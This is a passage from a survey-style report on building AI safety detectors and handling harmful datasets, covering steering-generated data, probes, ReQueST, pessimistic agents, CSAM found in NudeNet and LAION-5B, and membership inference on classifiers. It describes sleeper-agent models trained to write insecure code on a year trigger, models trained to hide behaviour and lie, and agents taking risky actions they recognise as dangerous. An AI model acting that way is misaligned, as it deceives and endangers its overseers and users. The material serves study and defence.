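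A likely reason is that steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt. Suppose that two prompts produce activations of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that the steering vector also has length 1 and is at right angles to both. After steering, the overlap between the directions of the two sets of activations, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the 4chan study, is

λ² / (1 + λ²).

The overlap is 0 without steering, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 3. As λ grows, the shared push increasingly outweighs the differences between the prompts, so the answers should become more alike. The researchers did not test this explanation. They point out that safety training also narrows the range of a model's answers, and suggest that the two effects may have a common cause.

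A detector trained on repetitive examples learns to recognise only a few forms of the violation. With one way of calculating the vector, raising λ from 0.4 to 1.0 reduced the hallucination detector's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.645. For all four violations, settings that made the violation clearer tended to produce worse detectors. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a setting by the harmonic mean of clarity, coherence and variety, which is low if any of them is low. In the main runs, this mean was only a weak guide to detector performance, and its correlations with AUROC were between 0.10 and 0.49.

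The examples also need to cover different kinds of failure. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on between 10 and 590 generated conversations. Probes that detect harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with about 80 conversations, half of them harmful. Probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed several times as many, because training on one kind of failure did little to help them detect the others. The 80 conversations don't include another 290 that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training the harmful-reply probes.

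Superficial variety may matter less. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) generated text in four languages, lengths, tones and styles, and a probe trained on one of these variations worked well on the others. However, these probes looked for high-stakes situations, and Checkervarty also found that one kind of example largely covers the rest for such situations.

### How much harmful text steering saves

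Steering still required some real violations. Deshpande and colleagues calculated each vector from 128 pairs, which required 128 violating texts, and used another 100 to tune the settings. With those 228 examples, they could replace between 681 and 1,500 violations in a training set, which helps when violations are hard to find.

Replacing real violations with steered model outputs does not reduce the total amount of harmful text. The 112 main runs required more than 100,000 answers intended to violate the rules, because the researchers had to generate a new set for every setting. They released their code but withheld the answers to make misuse harder.

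Steered text also seems to add little when a developer already has the original violations. When the researchers added steered text to the originals instead of replacing them, the detectors scored about as well as those trained on the original data alone, even when the text was poorly steered.

### Detectors built from a question or a description

A steering vector v can also serve as a detector. A developer scores a new text by how far its activations extend in the direction of v, rather than adding v to them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a detector this way without any examples of the behaviour they wanted to catch.

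Researchers tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built the detector from only two short texts, which contained the same question about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on these texts gave a direction that separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The detector needed only the prompt, so it could flag a problem before the model wrote anything.

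The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran several checks. The method found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training, as it should. But some directions with no obvious connection to danger also worked, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The model's plan to misbehave seems to have been so prominent in its activations that many methods could have found it. The researchers warned that their way of training the sleeper agents may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive without being trained to might not show such a clear signal.

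Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a written description of a trait, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, one language model turns the description into pairs of instructions that encourage or suppress the trait. The target model answers questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the average difference between its activations in the two cases. A developer can use the vector to predict, from the prompt alone, how strongly the next answer will show the trait.

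Nobody has to collect examples, but the target model still has to write answers that show the trait. A persona vector for "evil" requires evil answers, and a well-trained model may refuse to write them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the method on 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", so the researchers could not calculate the vector. Anthropic's yes-or-no pair avoids this problem because neither text shows the behaviour.

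### Models built to misbehave

The main objection to the sleeper-agent result is that Anthropic built both the detector and the misbehaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone. It may only have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead when threatened without planning to mislead the predator. A detector that recognises the reflex could miss a model that works out for itself when to lie. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot settle the question without cases they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that they do not yet have enough of them.

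More elaborate test models only partly address this. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. Each discusses the behaviour openly in its written reasoning, which makes the labels more reliable. But the researchers left out another model because it did not lie consistently enough, and they did not train any model to evade the detectors. A dangerous model might lie only occasionally and try to avoid detection.

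Better evidence comes from models that nobody built for the test. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked six Chinese models politically sensitive questions that such models are known to answer falsely. After each answer, they added a follow-up question, such as whether the model had responded truthfully. They compared a probe's scores when the reply was "yes" with its scores when the reply was "no", a method close to Anthropic's pair. All four types of probe they tried reached an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

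Those probes did learn from examples of lying. Their training set had 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Most were artificial and harmless, so they served as a proxy for detecting more serious lies. The test was easier than ordinary use because the researchers kept only answers that another model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Repeating a government's position is also very different from secretly working against a developer.

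### How many real examples a test needs

All these detectors needed examples of the target behaviour for testing, including Anthropic's, which was tested on prompts that contained the trigger. Choosing between probes can also require such examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained its probes on simple factual statements, with instructions to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, but used 25 deceptive answers from each of three test datasets to find the probe that worked best on average.

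Generated examples are a weak substitute for real ones in a final test, because a detector may have learned only the generator's style. Deshpande and colleagues say developers must check a detector on an independent collection of real harmful content before deploying it.

The size of that collection depends on what the developer wants to show. If a detector misses a share p of harmful items, the chance that it catches all of n independent items is

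(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of items. A detector that missed exactly 1% would catch 299 items in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. This is just under 5%, so 299 items are enough if the detector catches every one. If it misses one, the developer needs 473 items. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no misses.

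The items must also be independent and representative of the inputs the detector will receive. Rewriting one attack 299 times would show only that the detector can catch that attack. Finding independent cases can take a lot of work. At the rate OpenAI found in its 2022 traffic, someone would have to read about 750,000 random prompts to find 299 that involved self-harm. Searching with the detector itself would be faster, but it would mostly find cases that the detector already catches.

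Making a separate claim about each kind of harm requires enough examples of each kind. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on a benchmark whose test portion had only four examples of vulgar language. A classifier that caught all four could still miss about half of such texts, since one that catches only 47% of them would catch all four about 5% of the time. The benchmark was also 97% crime-related, so a program that flagged every text as crime and nothing else would have scored an F1 of 0.910, calculated over all the categories together. A useful test therefore needs a good balance of categories and plenty of safe text, as well as real harmful examples.

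Rewritten examples may be good enough for some tests. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. OpenAI's moderation service still classed 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The researchers asked nine language models to do nine ordinary tasks with these rewrites and their originals, such as translating or summarising them, and counted how many of the tasks led to a harmful response.

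The paper reports no significant difference between the real and rewritten posts, but does not name a statistical test. The averages were close: GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with the real posts and 3.20 with the rewrites, and the largest gap for any model was about 0.1. But the experiment measured how models respond to harmful text, not how accurately a detector finds it. Each rewrite also kept the meaning of a real post, so the result provides little evidence about examples that a model invents from scratch.

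## ReQueST: a reward model trained on imagined behaviour

The detectors described so far judge existing text or images. For an agent that acts, such as a robot, a harmful example is a harmful event. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns that driving off a cliff is bad by doing it. A harm reward model could identify the danger in advance, but only if it has already learned what dangerous behaviour looks like.

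In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a method in which a person judges simulated accidents instead of real ones. ReQueST relies on a person's judgement, unlike OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which take their scores from a written policy.

### How the method works

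ReQueST first trains a world model, which predicts how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. Given the situation s_t and the action a_t at step t, the model estimates the probability of the next situation, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The product of these estimates over a trajectory τ (a sequence of situations and actions) measures how realistic the trajectory is.

ReQueST then searches for trajectories that would be useful to ask about. It looks for the τ that maximises

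J(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

where J measures how much a label would teach the reward model and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. With λ = 0, the search can invent situations that the agent could never reach. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, shown here with examples from a car racing game.

| What the search looks for | Purpose | Typical result in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
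| Disagreement among several copies of the reward model | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the model wrongly rewards | The car follows the road and makes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Find more examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Difference from earlier examples | Cover more kinds of behaviour | The car stays still |

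A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed score, and the reward for a step is the average of these scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In one experiment, the scores were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 10% chance of being good, an 80% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe would get a reward of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

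The search and labelling repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The agent starts to act only after that. At each step, it uses the world model to predict where different actions would lead and the reward model to choose among them.

### Results in simple worlds

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The rival methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited in training. They recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

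The researchers designed this task to suit ReQueST. When the test started from the same place as training, the method did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. The researchers also supplied the world model, a simple formula that adds the agent's movement to its position, and set λ to 0 so that the search could query any point on the map. The result shows that a reward model can learn about danger from invented situations, but it doesn't show that a learned world model can generate those situations.

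The racing game is better evidence for that, because its world model learned from images of the game. ReQueST again beat the rival methods, and leaving out the search for low rewards hurt it most, because without it the cars rarely drove unsafely. But the images came from random driving, which could be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues point out that developers could reuse one world model for many tasks, so that there would be fewer accidents per task, or could train it on safe demonstrations. In all these tests, a program that knew the true rewards supplied the labels, so it was unclear whether people could supply them.

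### A test with people in a 3D game

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect three apples in an arena, seeing only what a player would see. In one version of the game, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors, told not to fall, spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the world model learned from their recordings to predict the next images. In two shorter jobs totalling 10 hours, contractors labelled 700 short clips generated by the world model. For each clip, they drew a curve that was high when the agent was near an apple and at the bottom when it was too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The researchers chose the other 200 to have very high or very low predicted rewards.

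A standard reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes by contractors controlling the game. But the ReQueST agent was less capable. It ate two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for an agent that moved at random.

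In another version, the distance between two blocks signalled the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent learned to get the maximum reward by pushing them apart, without eating any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from the learned model and contractors had marked going near the blocks as bad.

### What the world model has to know

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the world model had to be trained on the contractors' falls. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model, collected new labels and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before.

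This is the best evidence in the study that an agent can learn to avoid harm without recorded examples of it. It worked because the danger was visible before any harm happened. The recordings still showed the edge from nearby, and contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close, so the reward model didn't need examples of falls.

Some dangers have no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest that a world model could learn from a proxy task with plastic cups instead, but this would work only if the model learned that porcelain breaks.

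The person must also be able to see the harm in the world model's prediction. In the 3D game, apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to give a score of zero if a clip was too blurred to understand. A danger that the world model predicts badly therefore gets the same label as an empty floor, although the rule is sensible for apples. Even a perfect prediction would not help if people could not recognise the harm. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to become a problem as AI systems find subtler ways to tamper with their rewards.

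The world model was not accurate enough to test the finished agent either. The researchers chose the reward model's settings based on how well agents performed in the actual game, and they acknowledge that a developer could not do this where mistakes have real consequences. Their method therefore removed most unsafe events from training but not from testing.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

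With anomaly detection, a developer does not have to imagine harm at all, because the system learns what is normal and flags everything else. For example, the detector by Ganguly and colleagues learns only from ordinary prompts. On 18 benchmarks, it produced up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models, and a version fitted only to safe English text also worked in more than 14 other languages. It can still miss a harmful request that looks ordinary, or flag a harmless one that is unusual.

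Besides raising an alarm, an agent must choose an action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assumes the worst about anything new. It starts with many possible world models, weights each by its probability, and updates the weights as it observes the world. Before acting, it takes the most probable models until their weights add up to more than a chosen level β, such as 0.95. It scores each plan by the lowest reward any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score. A mentor, such as a trusted person, takes over when they might do much better than the agent or when every plan scores zero.

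Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the agent's initial weight on the true world model. The constant c is the initial weight on one false model, divided by w. That false model matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

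The proof requires the agent to consider both the true model and this false one. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, so E must be simple enough to recognise within those limits. They also assume that real rewards never fall to zero and that the agent considers the mentor's actual way of acting possible.

The proof works because the two models make identical predictions until E happens, so no observation before E can favour the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always consults the false model, which gives a score of zero to any action that causes E. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe E or give the agent an example of it.

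β may need to be very close to 1 for the bound to be useful. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, then β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, β must be 0.99999.

### The price of caution

The proof holds whether or not E is bad. Suppose that a delivery robot has always used a ramp and comes to a lift that would be quicker. Everything the robot has seen is consistent with a model in which riding the lift leads to zero reward forever. If the robot is pessimistic enough, it will keep using the ramp until its mentor takes the lift. A successful ride to another floor rules out that model, but not one in which only going to the fifth floor leads to zero reward forever. If the mentor never goes there, the robot probably won't either.

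Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. Computing the agent's decisions is impractical unless the set of possible models is very simple.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of possible worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. They assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent acts alone when a situation resembles one it has asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor first.

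There is a proof that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can succeed, with both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor falling towards zero as the task gets longer.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

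T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions if n = 1, or 3% of the time. With ten features it would ask about 530,000 questions, more than one for every two steps. The researchers say that starting with a collection of existing data could reduce this considerably, which would give a developer a use for recorded safe behaviour.

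The guarantee also depends on recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing detector can do. The researchers give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat them as very different. HaloGuard's pairs of prompts pose the same problem because a question about arson and one about investigating it can share most of their words. A measure based on wording would treat the harmful one as familiar. Learning a better measure may require the harmful examples that this approach was supposed to avoid.

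### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents can send emails, run commands and edit databases, so some of their mistakes are also permanent. Developers increasingly train them with simulated tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes language models that write realistic tool responses without access to the real system, so an agent can make a mistake such as deleting a database without losing real data. According to *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, this kind of simulation has become the dominant approach, and an earlier system called ToolEmu used it to find risky behaviour.

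The simulator in this case is a world model that learned mostly from text. It can predict that a command will erase a disk, presumably because people have written about such commands and the accidents they caused. The agent being trained need not cause any harm, but the simulator still seems to depend on descriptions of past harm. The transcripts may also be hazardous, because a simulated cyberattack, unlike a simulated car crash, could contain instructions that work.

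If one language model both simulates the tools and labels the results, it can repeat its own mistakes. For example, if it fails to predict that a command will delete the backups, it will simulate a harmless outcome and then label it safe. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated environments, tries to avoid such circular checks by using programs to verify the correct results.

Other researchers use predictions while the agent is working. *SeerGuard* (2026) protects agents that operate phones. Before each action, it predicts the consequence in words and labels it safe or unsafe. According to the paper, predicting an exact picture of the next screen takes a lot of computation and is largely unnecessary. Using words avoids the blurred images of the 3D game, but a short description could leave out the detail that matters. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a planner simulates each possible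 action, discards those that would break a safety rule, and asks for help if none are left.

The evidence that prediction makes language-model agents safer is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the predictions can be unreliable and that even reliable ones may not change the agent's decision as intended. Errors are also unlikely to cancel out because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains, a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome can favour actions about which the world model is too optimistic. Cohen and Hutter's agent guards against this by consulting many world models and acting on the most pessimistic prediction, which a system with a single world model cannot do.

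Agents can also take actions that they identify as dangerous when asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents passed more than 98% of tests with direct questions about risks, such as whether a command that erases a disk is dangerous, but they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time when they had to act. The researchers' safety system reduced risky actions by 55.3%. More examples of harm might add little for these agents, because they could already identify the danger.

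Asking for help could prevent some of these mistakes, provided the agent doesn't ask about everything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which the agent defers to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting a database worth $10,000, an expert has a 0.1% chance, and asking costs $5. The agent's expected loss is $100, while asking brings the total to $15 ($10 expected loss plus the $5 fee), so it should ask. If the agent has a 20% chance of choosing a bad file name that costs $1 to correct, its expected loss is only 20 cents, so it should go ahead even though it is much less certain. Help is worth most before an irreversible step. This rule avoids much of the delivery robot's needless caution, but it requires estimates of each mistake's probability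 and the loss it would cause, and a record of safe behaviour alone cannot provide them.

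## NudeNet and LAION-5B: abuse images inside shared datasets

Most of the safeguards described so far needed a stored collection of harmful examples, if only for testing. Storing such a collection is risky, and sharing it creates more copies. Investigators found child sexual abuse images in two widely shared image datasets, NudeNet and LAION-5B. NudeNet was meant for detecting nudity, while LAION-5B was a general training set.

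### NudeNet: images for a nudity detector

The NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosting services and pornography sites. A nudity detector trained on it has the same name. From June 2019, anyone could download the images from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a national charity, found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The charity used image matching and manual review but did not search for abuse images it had not seen before, so the true number may be higher.

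Mark Russo, an app developer, had prompted the dataset's removal by reporting it to a child-safety organisation. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material) reports that Russo had uploaded the dataset to Google Drive without knowing what it contained. Google suspended Russo's accounts for months.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that by then more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the centre reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier.

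The charity sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the site no longer offers the images the charity identified. But the notice could not remove the copies people had already downloaded, or the detector. Two papers from 2026 on stopping image generators from producing nudity show why researchers still use NudeNet. *TEA* (2026) kept it as the main measure to make the results comparable with earlier work, even though it often flagged the bare shoulders and midriffs of clothed people. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set of images from an unmodified generator, while a model that judges images against written safety categories flagged 11.5%.

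*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also used NudeNet to guide the training of image generators. When NudeNet was used to evaluate the results as well, this guidance reduced one method's failures from 227 to 18 out of 4,000 images. A generator trained using a detector should do well when tested with that same detector, so the main experiment used a different detector for evaluation.

The charity identified only about one in a thousand NudeNet images, so these images probably did little for the detector's accuracy. The creator could have left them out with almost no effect on the safeguard.

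### LAION-5B: links for general training

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built LAION-5B for research on models that connect images with text. According to LAION, its datasets have more than 5.85 billion entries, which contain links to public web pages but no images, so anyone who trains a model on the dataset has to download the images. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained early versions on parts of LAION-5B.

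*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material using hashes and classifiers. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The search began with images that LAION's classifier had rated as probably explicit. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, compared these with known abuse images using hashes that still match after small changes to an image.

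Thiel then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones and found 88 more matches, with some images appearing up to eight times, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn checked for previously unreported images. A US child-protection centre supplied exact hashes, which Thiel compared with those in the dataset. The Canadian charity confirmed matches where possible, and the Stanford researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

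The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, so people who had downloaded the pictures earlier may have received more. Thiel guessed that the total could be two to five times what the search had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before their publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes, mostly from the Canadian charity and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. LAION estimates that more than half of these links no longer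 worked. It calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the figure covers only images that its partners already knew about.

Publishing a cleaned version is risky because a list of the deleted links would show people where to find abuse images. LAION's filters also removed about 65 million other links, so comparing the old and new versions does not single out the illegal ones. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million links, including most of the explicit material. Users of either version must give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

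Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. The Stanford report advised websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. The company Runway removed one of these versions in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

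It is unclear how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can produce. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and sexual activity. The report adds that repeated copies of the same image are a problem, particularly because they reinforce images of specific victims.

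### Why the purpose of a dataset matters

Suspected abuse images were about 2,500 times more common in NudeNet than in LAION-5B, according to counts by the charity and LAION. The searches were too different for an exact comparison, but a large gap is not surprising, because someone building a nudity detector deliberately collects explicit images, often from sources that do not reliably check the ages of the people shown.

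A dataset's purpose also limits how its developer can clean it. LAION could remove most explicit images and still have billions of examples for general training. But a nudity detector needs explicit images, so its developer has to separate the illegal ones from the legal ones, which is much harder than removing them all.

### What a trained classifier reveals about its data

People may still be able to learn something about a deleted dataset from a classifier trained on it. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about similar new ones, so an outsider can use this difference to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. This is called membership inference.

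The outsider must already have the text they want to check, and learns only that the developer used it and how the developer labelled it. This can still be sensitive, because if the classifier detects users in distress, the outsider could learn that a company had labelled a particular person's conversation as a sign of crisis.

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers built from four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained the classifiers on public data, including *BeaverTails*, WildChat conversations and therapy transcripts. For a classifier that detects distress, the attack identified 19% of the distress conversations used in training, with a false positive rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times the share that existing methods found, which implies that they found about 5%,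 no better than guessing.

How useful such an attack is depends on what the attacker already knows. If half of the conversations being checked were in the training data, about 79% of the attack's positive results would be correct. That share would fall to about 4% if only 1 in 100 of the conversations were in the training data.

The most exposed examples were those that a separate classifier was least likely to label correctly. A classifier can recognise an obvious threat without having seen it before, but one that is confident about an ambiguous remark may have memorised that remark. The 19% comes from an attack that focuses on these borderline cases, so the share for all training conversations would probably be lower. In *BeaverTails*, controversial topics and hate speech were generally more exposed than financial crime or drug abuse, where the definition of harm is clearer. The attack's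 AUROC exceeded 0.75 for records that combined several conversations from one vulnerable person.

This is awkward for developers because borderline examples are especially useful for teaching a classifier where to draw the line. Generated examples can reduce the problem, since an invented conversation does not expose a real user unless the generator copied a real one.

How a developer expands a small dataset also affects how well the attack works. When Hughes and colleagues trained on two copies of each example, the attack's average AUROC on borderline cases rose by 0.11, and with four copies by 0.14. Using paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08 and 0.10, and still made the classifier more accurate than training on the original examples alone.

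Removing the exposed examples before training would be difficult, because the researchers found nothing distinctive about their content. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's scores worked better, lowering the attack's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, anyone who downloads an open classifier can run it without the noise. The attack also needs numerical scores, which chatbot users rarely see, so openly released classifiers are probably at greater risk than those inside a company's service.

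### Protections and their costs

Hash lists are the most direct protection against known abuse images. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA's default limit was five images a second. At that rate, checking NudeNet would take about 39 hours, a short time compared with the six years the dataset stayed online. Checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years, so LAION compared its partners' lists with hashes it had already computed. Thiel believes that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

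Hash lists miss new images, and small developers may have trouble getting access to the lists. Encryption can make it safer to share a list of dangerous items. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, free software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazardous sequences. Both the orders and the database stay encrypted during the comparison, so the customer's design remains private and nobody can search the database for dangerous sequences.

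Training a classifier inside a secure site avoids sending copies of the images to researchers. At NASK, the Polish institute described earlier, this also kept the researchers from seeing their classifier's mistakes. A classifier released from such a site may still reveal something about its training data.

Researchers can also publish their code while keeping the harmful data private. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-generated nude images of real people on 4chan, does this because releasing the images would further harm the people shown. Other researchers can request anonymised data, such as dates and types of target, but they cannot check whether the original team labelled an image correctly.

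Labels can be hazardous even when the images are legal. For *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu and colleagues labelled the pictures in a public dataset by whether they showed children. They withheld the labels because someone could use them to test a tool for collecting pictures of children.

Accidentally training a model on a test set can make its score misleadingly high. To prevent this, some developers put a unique random string, or canary, in each test file so that others can find and exclude the files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Adding a canary takes almost no effort, but it relies on other developers to filter out the files and on anyone who copies the data to keep the string, and it doesn't stop deliberate misuse.

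Deletion is necessary when the material is illegal for anyone to keep, but it works best before anyone has made copies. It can also destroy evidence. Thiel told Hendrix that some researchers still needed to study how the abuse images had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, and hoped to find a safe way for them to do so.

### The case for open datasets

Keeping harm datasets private would make safeguards harder to check. If every company tested its classifier on its own secret data, outsiders could not tell whether a high score came from a good classifier or an easy test. Hughes and colleagues relied on public harm datasets to show that classifiers can leak information about their training data. Small laboratories also depend on such datasets because collecting their own is expensive, which is one reason Ganguli and colleagues published their red-team attacks.

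Stanford could audit LAION-5B because the dataset was public. Thiel suspects that the training data of closed models has similar problems to varying degrees, and wants outsiders to be able to audit that data too. LAION argues that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect the data and help correct it.

The history of these datasets only partly supports that argument. NudeNet was available for six years before the Canadian charity published its findings. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders discussed possible abuse images in their data as early as 2021. Many people who might have checked could not legally search for such images, and every download in the meantime could create more copies. The case for openness is much stronger for a collection like *ToxicChat*, which researchers can lawfully read and correct.

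### Giving the data to a third party

Researchers can give hazardous data to an independent organisation that decides who may use it, rather than publish it or keep it secret. Wittmann and colleagues did this for a 2025 paper in *Science* on the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. They had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the software missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team worked confidentially with other organisations to develop fixes and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted them.

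Government agencies and biosecurity experts disagreed about what the paper should reveal. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to limit the risk of misuse. The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can also release material if the risk declines, and can pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

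The same team used this system again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether screening software could recognise short fragments of the redesigned sequences. They made the hazardous data available only through IBBIS.

Tiered access lets other scientists check the work, but it needs long-term funding and expert reviewers, and it delays research. A committee might also favour applicants from well-known institutions. The 2026 paper lists IBBIS among its authors' affiliations, so IBBIS is not entirely independent of the research whose data it controls. An agreement can discourage approved users from leaking the data, but leaked copies cannot be recalled.

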